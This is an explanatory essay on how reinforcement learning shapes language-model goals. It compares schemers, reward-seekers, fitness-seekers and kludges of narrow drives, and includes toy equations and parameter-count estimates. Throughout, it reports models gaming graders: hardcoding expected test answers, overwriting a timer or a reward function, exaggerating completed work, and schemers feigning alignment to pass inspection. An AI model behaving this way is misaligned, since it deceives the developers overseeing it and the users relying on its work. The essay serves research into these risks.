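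Wheaton says a schemer must pursue goals, have some goals that extend beyond the current episode, understand the training goal, and know that it is a model in training. Pretraining gives a model concepts such as following directions and behaving ethically, because people write about these things. But he thinks pretraining creates little pressure toward long-term goals, since it scores each predicted word separately and a model gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy now for accuracy later.

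When fine-tuning begins, the model therefore already has a concept of the intended goal, and developers can also describe the goal in the prompt. Gradient descent only has to add a pointer to that concept, which may be flawed. For example, the model might aim to follow directions within ethical limits but misunderstand some of those limits. Wheaton argues that such a model still can't scheme, because it doesn't know of any difference between its own goal and the developers'. Its mistakes lower its reward, and as training corrects its concept, its goal improves too.

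Wheaton also doubts that gradient descent, which works in small steps, can lengthen a goal's horizon in the way Hubinger describes. Giving slightly more weight to later episodes isn't enough to make scheming worthwhile, and it distracts the model from its current task. Knowing about training doesn't help either if the model has no long-term goal to protect, so neither change would raise reward without the other.

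This objection is strongest if horizons lengthen gradually. Hubinger has in mind a proxy that loses its restriction to the current episode, and a drive toward coins may never have had that restriction. But Wheaton can reply that such a drive will not cause scheming until the model plans beyond the episode, and ordinary training on short tasks gives it no practice in doing so. He expects developers to train models on long-term goals eventually, but only after training on shorter tasks has given the model time to form a pointer to the right goal.

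His argument is less convincing as a case that the pointer will lead to what developers intend. A pretrained model has several concepts close to developers' intent, including "what the user asked for" and "what the grader will score highly". One commenter on Wheaton's essay pointed out that producing highly rated actions is also an extremely simple goal for a model that represents the training process. If some of the coding agent's tests are wrong, the corrections Wheaton relies on will push it toward the grader's standard and away from correct code. Wheaton excludes models that optimize directly for reward, so his argument counts against schemers but doesn't show that goals about the world will prevail. He also limits it to domains with plenty of pretraining data, which may exclude robot control.

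### When the model already knows about reward

The main reply to Turner is that a language model can meet his condition, because it already has a concept of reward from pretraining. A reasoning model can also write out its thoughts before it acts. The coding agent might write that the hidden tests probably include an empty list, then add code to handle one. If the attempt scores well, training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the sentence about the hidden tests.

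Reward also reinforces the sentence about the bug the agent was fixing. Over many attempts, though, thoughts that don't improve the score should tend to fade, as the blue wall did. Reward should therefore reinforce thinking about the grader most when it helps the agent score higher than thinking about the task alone would. Such thinking may add little to the score if the tests check exactly what the user wants, but it could add a lot if they are incomplete or wrong.

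Turner has accepted much of this reply. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he withdrew his earlier argument that a drive toward reward would have to form early, before the agent knew what reward was. He says he had been picturing robots that learn from scratch and had not fully understood that language models arrive "literate". He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, partly because training can strengthen a model's existing concept of reward. He also suggests that models may have learned from their pretraining data that smart AIs always try to get reward, and then act out that stereotype. He thinks it would be easy to make a language model prioritize reward on purpose, perhaps just by telling it to.

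Turner stands by his claim that reward is not by definition the agent's goal, and he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimizer unless developers set out to produce one. He argues that people who cite "reward hacking" against him confuse two kinds of behavior. An agent that writes the expected answers into its code to pass the tests has found an unintended solution to its task. A reward optimizer, in his sense, tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner reports that the model Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that gradually encouraged it to do so.

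The boundary between these kinds of behavior is less clear than Turner suggests. A commenter on Turner's 2025 essay mentioned a model that had to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another commenter replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, not part of it, though he agreed that there are probably borderline cases.

Turner's prediction is also narrow. A model would disprove it only if it chose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across many contexts, and tried to influence the signal itself. A coding agent that planned every line of code around what it expected the grader to reward, but never touched the reward function, would not count as a counterexample. So the prediction could come true even if reward-seekers, in the sense that matters for how goals form, were common.

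Turner says nobody knows how to reliably test for this kind of reward-seeking. Even when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may mean only that it wants to do well, it may be repeating how people write about AI, or it may want reward as a means to something else. OpenAI has since reported on its alignment blog that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about what the grader wants without special prompting. Its definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers models that want the grader's approval either as an end or as a means. Researchers have also begun to measure the behavior directly. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* finds that the preference for hints about reward over direct instructions grows during training, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether changing a model's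 beliefs about its grader changes what it does.

These findings show that concepts of the grader are active when models act, but many of the models' other habits still look like the drives Turner describes. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that the bad habits people see in everyday coding are mostly reflexes. For example, Claude Opus may exaggerate how much of a task it has completed. It readily agrees that the user dislikes this, but it is nearly impossible to make it stop. A model flexibly trying to please its user, or even to please a careless judge, should stop once it learned that the habit didn't work.

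A researcher behind the study of contrastive belief updates objected that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The post's author replied that they accepted this, and that their claim was about which behavior appears in which context. Another commenter doubted that the distinction is sharp, because a reflex can draw on sophisticated knowledge elsewhere in the network. For example, if the coin agent's network computed the feature r, a single fixed weight on it would send the agent wherever it believed the reward was, without any planning. If pretrained networks contain many such features, training could build a kludge of drives, some about code and users and others about the grader.

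## The view that a goal of being rewarded or selected is cheapest

Drives about the grader may have an advantage over drives about code and users, if training can build both, because every training task has a grader. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made an early case of this kind in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback across many kinds of task. The people giving feedback sometimes make mistakes, so a model that always does what they intend will score lower than one that works out what they will reward. A model that understands its own training can use this strategy on every task. Cotra called this "playing the training game", and she didn't assume that the model would want reward for its own sake.

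In *Appendices without specific countermeasures*, Cotra describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognizing the color red. They would then choose a reward that seems to require this ability, such as a reward for approaching red objects. Finally, they would correctly predict that the trained model does something else, perhaps approaching purple objects because gradient descent more naturally produces that behavior. She would want many such results in different domains.

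By default, Cotra expects training to use an ability the model already has if using it raises the score. Predicting what a grader will like is such an ability. But a model can use it to pursue many different goals, so we can't infer from Cotra's expectation which of them the model will have.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, address that question in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025. They first consider which goals training would select for, and then which of those it would form most easily.

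### From an action to influence in deployment

Mallen and Shlegeris treat a model's behavior as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the network that affect the model's actions. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it. Training selects for a pattern if the actions it promotes increase its influence in deployment.

They draw the consequences of an action as a causal graph. For the coding agent, the main path runs like this:

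action → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → some long-term goal

Reward strengthens the patterns that favored the rewarded actions, and these patterns then shape what the deployed model does. A deployed model has access to real resources, which it could use to gain power and pursue an outcome decades away. This causal graph also has side branches, such as the reward number in the log files, which does not affect the weights.

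One can predict how strongly training selects for a goal by finding the goal on the graph and asking whether a model that pursued it competently would end up with influence in deployment.

| What the model wants | Position on the graph | When pursuing it earns the highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Before reward | Only if the tests and the reward model measure correctness perfectly |
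| A high number in the log files | On a side branch | Until the model can edit the log |
| Reward on the current task | Just before selection | Always |
| Influence in deployment | At selection | As long as reward is the only way to get influence |
| Paperclips in fifty years | After selection | As long as getting deployed is the best route to paperclips |

Training selects a model whose goal is reward because, in this simplified graph, the model's actions can affect selection only through reward. Training also selects a model whose goal is paperclips in fifty years, because that model seeks reward as a means to its goal. Mallen and Shlegeris summarize this as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for".

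They call a model a *fitness-seeker* if it wants, for its own sake, to be selected or to get something that fairly directly causes selection. The best-known kind wants reward. Fitness-seekers and schemers can both reach the top score, and so can a kludge, a mix of narrow drives, if those drives have the right strengths. A model with the goal its developers intended usually can't, because their reward is flawed.

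Developers can narrow this gap by fixing the tests or by changing the instructions to match the reward. An agent told during training to pass the tests, even when the tests are wrong, can earn full reward just by following instructions. Researchers call this second method inoculation prompting.

The graph changes once developers inspect their models before release. They might run an "honest test", a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that wants reward on the current task should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants influence in deployment should decline, as should a schemer. Selection then depends on the inspection as well as on reward, so a model that cares only about reward is no longer among those most likely to be selected.

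Even without inspection, fitness alone doesn't determine which goal forms. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis's probability depends on how well it fits the evidence and how plausible it was beforehand. In their model, how well a goal scores corresponds to the fit with the evidence, and inductive bias corresponds to the initial plausibility.

### One goal for every task

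The argument for expecting a fitness-seeking goal rather than a kludge of narrow drives is that a fitness-seeking goal applies to more tasks. Suppose the coding agent meets a new kind of task for which it has no suitable drive, but it can predict what would score well. If some part of the network uses that prediction to choose actions, training strengthens that part. This can happen on nearly every task, whereas training strengthens a narrow drive only on the tasks where it applies.

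Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn from text. Each passage strengthens the model's memory of that passage and also its grasp of general patterns that would have helped predict it. Because so many passages strengthen the general patterns, these come to make up much of what the model learns, and they become more general as models grow. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning: tracking what the grader prefers works in many environments, so more training should make a model more likely to discover and rely on this strategy.

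A general goal may also take fewer parameters than many narrow drives. A rough estimate used for Hubinger's argument is that pointing to one concept takes about 20 bits. If a narrow drive needs 20 bits for its object and another 20 to specify when it applies, an agent that faces ten kinds of grading would need 400 bits for ten separate drives, but only 20 for a single pointer to "what the grader rewards". With two kinds of grading, the separate drives would need 80 bits.

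If each extra bit halved a goal's chances, even the 60-bit difference would make kludges practically impossible. But current models have many habits that look like narrow drives, so either training favors short descriptions much less strongly than that, or narrow drives have some other advantage. Pretraining may already have supplied many of them, and they are also fast. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a fitness-seeker can use the same quick habits, though it needs to know when to override them.

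A bigger problem for the argument is that goals about the outside world can be general too. "Do what the user asked" applies to every coding task and needs only one pointer, just like "do what the grader rewards". The two goals differ only where the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. An agent that follows the user will lose reward in those cases, but it could recover most of it with a few narrow exceptions, such as a habit of special-casing tests that look broken. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that intended goals might survive this way, with a weaker kludge of unintended drives making up for the lost reward.

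How many exceptions a goal of following the user would need depends on how graders go wrong. If they all make the same two or three mistakes, a goal of following the user plus two or three bad habits is still fairly simple. If every environment has its own mistakes, the list of exceptions becomes long, and a single goal about the grader replaces the whole list. So generality counts strongly against large kludges, but it favors a goal about the grader over a goal about the user only to the extent that graders' mistakes vary.

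Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that misbehavior in current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Its examples are models that write expected answers into their code, train on the test set, or play down problems with their work. The essay describes this misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent, which roughly fits a general goal of following instructions with a growing list of exceptions.

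### The schemer's extra rule

A single long-term goal also works in every context, so generality gives schemers the same advantage over kludges. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs some computation amounting to "seek reward only while it serves my goal, and otherwise do something else". In training, seeking reward is always the best option, so the model never acts on the second half of this rule. Mallen suggests that the unused part might atrophy, if it formed at all, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

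It isn't obvious what would make the rule atrophy. Reward can't directly strengthen or weaken a computation that never affects the model's actions, just as it never changed the coin agent's weight on a feature that was always zero.

Weight decay might remove a goal that training doesn't reinforce. This common technique shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights that nothing reinforces gradually disappear. The number of steps needed to halve such a weight is about 0.69 divided by the product of the learning rate and the decay strength. With typical pretraining values of 0.0003 for the learning rate and 0.1 for the decay strength, halving takes about 23,000 steps. Reinforcement learning on large models often uses a much lower learning rate. At 0.000001, with the same decay strength, halving would take about seven million steps, far longer than a typical run. Most weights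 also serve several purposes, and training would keep restoring those that are useful for something else.

Accidental damage could remove the exception faster, since updates meant for other purposes constantly disturb the network. Training repairs damage to the model's pursuit of reward, because that damage lowers its score, but it doesn't repair damage to the exception, which leaves the score unchanged. Cave fish lost their sight partly in this way, since natural selection no longer removed mutations that harmed their unused eyes. But nobody has measured how fast this would happen in a network, and large networks may have enough spare capacity that updates rarely disturb any particular rule.

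The pressure is stronger if the rule is sometimes used in training. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to sometimes mistake traps for real opportunities, and training would penalize those mistakes. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a July 2026 analysis by an AI safety research group, similarly suggests that a scheming motive may predict rewarded actions slightly less well than a sincere one, because schemers sometimes defect. The sincere motive could then gain on the scheming one even if it started out much weaker.

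But this pressure is proportional to the reward lost through mistakes. If the schemer misjudges one attempt in a thousand and gets nothing for it, its average reward falls by at most 0.001. The resulting pressure is at least 200 times weaker than that from a reward difference of 0.2.

If a schemer never misjudges when to defect, it earns the same reward as a model that wants reward for its own sake, and the starting point matters more. Geodesic modeled a choice among three options, two of which tied for the highest reward. Whichever of the two was more likely at the start increased its lead, because each update was proportional to how often the model already chose that option. So if pretraining left a model somewhat more inclined to scheme than to want reward for its own sake, reinforcement learning could widen that gap. This effect fades as the model stops failing, whereas even a small penalty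 for misjudged defections would continue.

Whether the exception atrophies also depends on how the network produces it. The network may derive it by planning instead of storing it as a separate rule. A model that plans well and has the goal of getting coins can work out that it no longer needs to score well once a better way to get coins turns up. Training constantly uses the model's planning ability, so that ability is unlikely to atrophy. If the model writes out its reasoning from "I want coins in the long run" to "so I should pass these tests", a good score reinforces the whole chain, including the long-term goal.

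Mallen's argument fits this case better if we state it in terms of a calculation whose answer never changes. During training, a model that wants coins would always conclude that it should get reward, so the network can store that conclusion instead of working it out again. A reward-seeker still has to work out how to earn reward on each task, because that varies. Training that penalizes long chains of thought would favor dropping the step that is always the same.

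The same reasoning can count against reward-seekers. If the same set of tests graded every task, a network seeking reward would always conclude that it should pass the tests, and it could store that conclusion instead. So the argument is a reason to expect reward-seeking only when training is varied enough that no simpler substitute works on every task.

Mallen and Shlegeris also accept that the large number of possible long-term goals is a reason to expect schemers. On the earlier rough estimate, the schemer's extra machinery would have to take more than 19 bits to specify for simplicity alone to favor one fitness-seeking goal.

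An honest test should in principle show whether a model has lost its exception, since a schemer would decline the offer and a model that simply wanted reward would take it. In practice, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responds to almost any such test with very long reasoning about what the testers want it to think they want, and this reasoning permits nearly any interpretation. So for now, the claim that unused scheming decays rests on these arguments about mechanism, and there is little direct evidence for or against it.

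### A toy model of how reward reasoning spreads

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, expresses the generality argument in equations. Its author also worked on the 2025 study *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, which found models reasoning about reward although nobody had intended this. The essay examines whether something peculiar about the training caused this reasoning or we should expect it more generally.

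Take one training environment, such as a set of coding tasks that all use the same kind of grader. On each attempt, the model either reasons about reward or doesn't. Let p be the chance that it does. Let s_R be its expected reward when it does and s_L its expected reward when it doesn't. (The L stands for "local", because the author has in mind skills that help in one environment and may not help much in others.) Its overall expected reward is

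R = p × s_R + (1 − p) × s_L

Each of these three quantities is a sigmoid of a trainable variable, which keeps it between 0 and 1:

p = σ(z), s_R = σ(x), s_L = σ(y)

Training moves each variable in the direction that increases R, at a speed proportional to how much R would change. The slope of a sigmoid whose value is p is p(1 − p), so the speeds are:

| Variable | What it controls | Speed |
|---|---|---|
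| z | How often the model reasons about reward | a_z × p(1 − p) × (s_R − s_L) |
| x | Its skill when it does | a_x × p × s_R(1 − s_R) |
| y | Its skill when it doesn't | a_y × (1 − p) × s_L(1 − s_L) |

The essay calls the constants a_z, a_x and a_y "learnabilities". These speeds fit its description that each skill improves in proportion to how many attempts use it and levels off near perfect reward. The speed of z also matches, up to a constant factor, the rule in Geodesic's analysis that the push on an option is its probability times its advantage over the average.

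Here is an example with made-up numbers. The model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts, and doing so helps: s_R is 0.6 and s_L is 0.4. All three learnabilities are 1. At the start,

- z moves at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.00198
- x moves at 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0024
- y moves at 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.2376

The variable behind local skill changes 120 times as fast as the one behind reward reasoning. Reasoning about reward works better at first, but it happens so rarely that training seldom reinforces it, while 99 in 100 attempts improve the local skill. After about 3.3 units of time, the local skill has also reached 0.6, so reward reasoning no longer has an advantage, and the model still reasons about reward in barely more than 1% of attempts.

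If both skills had stayed fixed, reward reasoning would eventually have become dominant. But it would have taken about 540 units of time to reach half of all attempts, about 160 times as long as the local skill took to catch up.

The author finds that reward reasoning can outcompete local skill in a single environment in two ways. It can start with an advantage so large that local skill is slow to catch up, or the skill of reasoning about reward can improve quickly enough to surpass local skill.

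### More environments

Suppose there are N environments, all alike, and a fraction c of what the model learns in one carries over to each of the others. Adding these contributions multiplies learnability by 1 + (N − 1)c. A habit of working out what the grader rewards might carry over well, while knowledge of one code library's quirks probably wouldn't.

In the example, if reward reasoning carries over completely and local skill doesn't carry over at all, 120 environments are enough for the two variables to start at the same speed. If only a tenth of the reward reasoning carries over, about 1,190 environments are needed.

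These numbers depend heavily on how well local skill transfers. Suppose reward reasoning transfers completely and only 1% of local skill does. As environments are added, the ratio between the two learnabilities approaches 100, which is less than the 120 needed, so reward reasoning never starts out as fast as local skill, however varied the training is.

Starting at the same speed also doesn't guarantee that the habit of reasoning about reward will take over. With 120 environments, it takes over only if skill at reasoning about reward carries over along with the habit, because that skill then stays ahead of local skill and the advantage persists. If only the habit carries over, local skill catches up while the model still reasons about reward in less than 2% of attempts, and the habit needs about 300 environments to take over.

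*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the number of environments at which reward reasoning begins to dominate. Its main result is that the rarer reward reasoning is at the start, the higher this number is, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The paper concludes that training on enough different environments can make reward reasoning dominate however rare it is at first, provided that it starts with an advantage in skill and transfers well while local skill hardly transfers.

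The line follows from the equations. When p is small and reward reasoning transfers fully, z moves at a speed roughly proportional to N × p, so if reward reasoning is ten times rarer, about ten times as many environments are needed to compensate. In the example where only the habit carries over, starting from 0.1% instead of 1% raises the number of environments needed from about 300 to about 3,000.

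The author also simulated environments that differ from one another. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and learning transfers better between closer points. Starting habits, skills and learnabilities varied at random. The same pattern appeared as long as reward reasoning gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than direct skill. Only the slopes of the lines are meaningful, and the simulations give little information about the actual number of environments, because the author rescaled the distances between environments to keep the thresholds in a convenient range.

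### What the toy model assumes

The author describes several of the model's assumptions as strong and unrealistic. The model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adds up what carries over between environments. It also trains on all the environments at once, though the author got qualitatively similar results with a sequence of increasingly difficult ones.

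Another assumption is that getting better at the task doesn't help the model reason about reward. This is hard to believe of a coding agent, which has to write working code whatever it is thinking about. The author suggests a version in which local skill also raises s_R, and notes that reward reasoning would then win more easily. In the worked example, improving local skill would no longer be enough to catch up, because reward reasoning would improve with it.

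In the model, both kinds of attempt can also reach perfect reward. That would be true if the agent could learn a separate trick for every faulty test. But if it can't anticipate some of the faults without thinking about the grader, local skill will earn less than perfect reward. Geodesic analyzed something like this case, in which honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and cheating always earns 1. When cheating was rare at the start, the model first learned to do the task honestly, then switched to cheating with enough further training. So whether reward reasoning eventually dominates may depend less on the number of environments than on whether ordinary skill can ever earn as much.

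Real training also samples a limited number of attempts, whereas in these equations even a one-in-a-million habit grows a little at every step. If a model reasons about reward once in a million attempts and training includes 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that it never does so, in which case training cannot reinforce that reasoning. Geodesic's simulations with small samples started from the same point but ended in quite different places, depending on what the model happened to try early on.

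The author wants to test the theoretical model on small, purpose-built language models, where researchers could set the starting habits and measure how much transfers. One proposed check is whether the habit spreads along a roughly sigmoidal curve, but this may be a weak test. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies a simplified stage of training in which skill has stopped improving and only the mix of reasoning strategies changes. Over a limited range of training, an S-shaped curve and a straight line both closely approximate its results when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A run that looked sigmoidal for a while would therefore be consistent with several accounts of what was happening inside it. Directly measuring whether reward reasoning transfers better than local skill, which the author also proposes, would be more informative.

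### Cost, and other habits that transfer

One commenter on *Physics of RL* thought that its model needed a term for the resources a skill uses. If reasoning about reward can replace many local skills, it achieves the same performance with far fewer resources, and training should arrive at it however rare it was at first. But if it still needs the local skill in every environment, it uses extra resources, and the AI being trained would do better to keep improving the local skill.

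For difficult coding tasks, the second possibility seems closer to the truth. An agent can know that the grader rewards fast code without knowing how to write it. So the kind of task probably matters as well as the number of environments. A thousand environments with clear instructions and accurate tests might encourage reward reasoning less than fifty with unclear instructions and inaccurate tests.

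Another commenter questioned whether an explicit focus on reward would help a model learn faster. Such a focus might lead the model to try more effective strategies and to apply what it learned in one setting to another. But narrower drives might make the best strategies easier to think of. An agent that cares about clean code may think of a good way to restructure a program sooner than one that is wondering what the grader checks.

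A further objection is that skills other than reward reasoning also transfer. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many environments and isn't a form of reward-seeking. One reply added that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers hope to produce are probably just as general. If such skills count as "local", then local skill transfers much better than it does in the toy model, and in the worked example even 1% transfer was enough to stop reward reasoning from ever starting at the same speed.

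The equations also contain nothing specific to thinking about reward. One could replace "reasons about reward" with "rereads the user's instructions" and get the same curves. The author acknowledges something close to this in a footnote, writing that much of the discussion would apply equally to other patterns that help on enough of the training tasks, such as seeking power as a means to something else. The author also counts a model as a reward-seeker whether reward is its final goal or a means to another goal, so the term covers both a schemer that reasons carefully about its grader and a model whose only goal is a high score.

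The toy model therefore supports the claim that varied training favors habits of thought that are useful almost everywhere. Whether training favors thinking about the grader or about the user depends on the gap in reward between the two habits, which developers can partly control. If the tests check exactly what the user asked for, s_R − s_L is zero, and adding environments does not spread the habit of thinking about the grader.

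## The view that the cost differences are too small or too ill-defined to decide

Each of the views above depends on some goals taking up less of a network's capacity than others, or being easier for training to reach. In his 2023 report on scheming AIs, Carlsmith tried to estimate the differences in capacity and concluded that they are probably tiny once a network understands the world well. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, raise a more basic objection. They doubt that a network has a separate part that holds its goal. If it doesn't, it's unclear what it would mean for a goal to take up a certain amount of capacity.

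### From a million parameters to fifty

Carlsmith compares the simplest goals of several kinds that would all earn a perfect score, including the goal the developers intended, reward on the current episode, and a long-term goal that would motivate scheming. He supposes that the intended goal is about as complicated as following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way.

He first estimates what it costs to store a concept at all. Models like GPT-4 seem to represent honesty, reward and a huge number of other things with something like a trillion parameters. Suppose that at most 1% of a trillion parameters goes to concepts as complicated as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 of them. Then each takes at most about

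(0.01 × 10^12) / 10,000 = 10^6 parameters.

A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters by not having honesty as its goal, or about a millionth of the network. Carlsmith thinks even this is too high. An unabridged dictionary has around 500,000 words, and if the same 1% held that many concepts, each would take about 20,000 parameters. (These figures are averages, so a particular concept could cost more.)

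But the schemer can't do without a concept of honesty, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. So the second step is to count only the pointer, meaning the parameters that direct the model toward a concept it already understands. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to understand, but it's much less clear that a mind that already understands both needs more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

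The third step is to estimate how many extra parameters the intended goal needs. Suppose the world model contains 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15. Each can have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient way of pointing to them needs at most 50 bits on average. If the pointer to the intended goal or reward is about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then a schemer's goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

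The number of concepts hardly matters here. A trillion-parameter network would need over a thousand concepts per parameter to reach 2^50, and with a million concepts the limit falls to 20 bits. The assumption about average length matters more, because an efficient code gives some concepts short pointers and others long ones. Reward could take more than 50 bits if it happened to be hard to point to.

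### Are complicated concepts harder to point to?

Carlsmith doubts that a more complicated concept needs a longer pointer. If the goal amounts to "go for that", it is unclear why the complexity of "that" should matter.

One possible answer treats the network's concepts as entries in a database, numbered from simplest to most complex. For example, pleasure might take 23 parameters to store and be at location 15, while wabi-sabi might take 10,000 parameters and be at location 125,355. In binary, the first location has 4 digits and the second has 17, so pointing to wabi-sabi takes 13 more bits.

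But this result comes entirely from the order of the list. A network might order its concepts by how often it uses them. It might give every concept an address of the same length, as a computer's memory does, so pleasure and wabi-sabi would take the same amount of information to specify. Or it might have nothing like numbered locations.

Carlsmith thinks the simplicity argument for scheming works better if it leaves out storage. Some concepts may, for whatever reason, be easier than others to turn into goals. Any concept that would motivate a model to seek power could serve as a schemer's goal, whereas far fewer concepts could serve as goals for the other kinds of model. Suppose the intended goal is at location 12,634, reward is at 35,364, and at least one suitable schemer's goal is among the first 100. Specifying these locations takes 14 bits, 16 bits and at most 7 bits, so the schemer's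 goal takes at least 7 fewer bits than the intended goal and at least 9 fewer than reward.

In this example, reward takes two more bits to specify than the intended goal, but only because of the locations Carlsmith happened to choose. His analysis suggests an advantage for whichever kind of goal has the most candidates. It doesn't imply that goals about the model generally take more or fewer bits to specify than goals about the world.

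### Fifty parameters or a factor of 10^15

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why the extra bits matter. As a share of a trillion parameters, it is negligible. But if each extra bit halves the chance that training selects a goal, 50 extra bits make that goal about a quadrillion (2^50) times less likely.

The first way of looking at it fits Carlsmith's argument about freed parameters. Suppose the coding agent fails 10% of its tasks, and doubling its parameters would halve its failures. Adding 50 parameters to its trillion would then raise its success rate by about 5 × 10^(−12). A schemer that forfeits its reward on one attempt in a thousand, because it mistakes a trap for an opportunity, loses 200 million times that amount. On this reading, almost anything else that affects reward would matter more than the length of a pointer.

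This reading is correct only if gradient descent favors simple goals solely because they help the model score higher, and if parameters are scarce enough that training would use any that were freed. Parameters may not be scarce, since Pakman and colleagues note that modern networks often contain far more than they need to fit their training data. But if a network has parameters to spare, freeing 50 more helps even less, so the conclusion still holds.

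On the other reading, extra bits in a pointer lower a goal's prior odds, meaning its odds before reward distinguishes between the goals. This requires more of gradient descent, which would have to reach equally good solutions in proportion to their share of the space of possible weights. Each extra bit would also have to halve that share. But a weaker effect could still matter. If each bit lowered a goal's odds by only 10%, 50 bits would lower them by a factor of about 190.

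Researchers have started to measure these shares. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) studies Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. It estimates that a randomly drawn network has about a 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) chance of falling in the region around Pythia 31M where networks behave almost identically to it. This is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per weight.

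This makes it risky to convert bits into parameters one for one, as the 50-parameter estimate does. If a pointer took 50 weights, and each had to be as precise as the average weight in Pythia, the prior odds would fall by about 2,000 bits. The real figure could be much lower, since the method tends to underestimate the size of these regions. The method also can't settle the dispute about goals, because it is too rough to detect a difference of 50 bits in a total of 1.2 billion.

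Scherlis and Belrose did find some support for the idea that the size of a region matters. They compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which was trained to do well on the training images and badly on others. The poisoned network occupied a smaller region, which fits the idea that training usually finds networks that generalize because those networks occupy larger regions.

But they think the strong version of this idea, in which training samples solutions exactly as Bayesian inference would, is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker version more reasonable, in which the chance that training ends up in a given basin is proportional to the basin's size. A basin is a region of weights that all lead downhill to the same low-error area. Within a basin, size may not predict where training ends up. For example, an agent that seeks reward and one that follows instructions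 might both be slight modifications of the same pretrained network. If they lie in the same basin, comparing basin sizes can't show which is more likely.

Pakman and colleagues' comparison of gradient descent with random sampling also counts against the strong version. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, their smallest network classified 58.7% of new digits correctly after gradient descent, compared with 28.5% for a typical random solution. With 600 digits, the figures were 88.5% and 75.0%.

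Carlsmith's estimates give a good reason to ignore a goal's complexity if it matters only by using up spare capacity. They don't rule out that complexity has a large effect on a goal's prior odds, and the evidence so far is too coarse to show how large that effect would be.

### Hydrogen, and concepts that training makes cheap

Carlsmith imagines that the simplest long-term goal, given a detailed world model, is to maximize the amount of hydrogen. If training selected very strongly for simple goals and its path didn't matter, a model trained entirely on collecting gold coins should end up as a schemer that aims to maximize hydrogen. That would be odd, because hydrogen never came up in training.

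He doubts this, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path training takes. Most stories about schemers involve goals with some connection to training, such as getting gold things for all time. Human goals also have an understandable relation to reproductive fitness, although the results of evolution probably depend heavily on its path too.

Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken a schemer's reason to scheme. A schemer plays along with training partly to protect its goal from change. If the goal isn't the simplest one available, training will keep pushing it toward something simpler, however well the model scores. Hubinger's answer, as Carlsmith reports it, is that the model should still play along because it might turn out to be the model that training's biases favor. But a model that can tell its goal isn't optimally simple has no reason to think so.

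Someone who believes in strong simplicity selection doesn't have to predict hydrogen. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training data can contain simplistic alternatives to the intended behavior even when only the intended behavior fits the data perfectly. In its example, a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications together point to one way of behaving, but a network might learn a simpler pattern that leaves out many of the edge cases. For the coding agent, this pattern could be "make the tests pass", which is much closer to its training than hydrogen is. But such a pattern loses reward whenever an omitted edge case comes up, so learning it would mean trading score for simplicity rather than choosing among goals that score equally well.

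Another way to avoid the hydrogen prediction is to suppose that training favors some concepts. Carlsmith points out that hydrogen probably isn't a simple concept for humans, but "threat" is, because threats mattered so much to our ancestors. Likewise, a concept that the model often has to attend to in training might be easier to represent or to turn into a goal.

Suppose that the length of a pointer depends on how often the model uses the concept, as in an efficient code. If the model used the concept of following the task in one decision out of eight and the concept of hydrogen in one out of a billion, the first pointer would take 3 bits and the second about 30. The goal of following the task would then take about 27 fewer bits to specify than the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen were the simpler idea in physics.

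Salience therefore removes much of the advantage a schemer gets from its wide choice of goals. But it helps both the intended goal and reward, since both matter throughout training. Some goals that could motivate scheming will also be salient, so one of them could still be the easiest goal for training to form.

Which of the other two gains more should depend on what the model has to think about. The coding agent reads the user's request at the start of every task, but it may never see its reward. However, the more often faulty tests make it useful for the agent to think about the grader, the easier it becomes for the agent to use the concept of reward as a goal.

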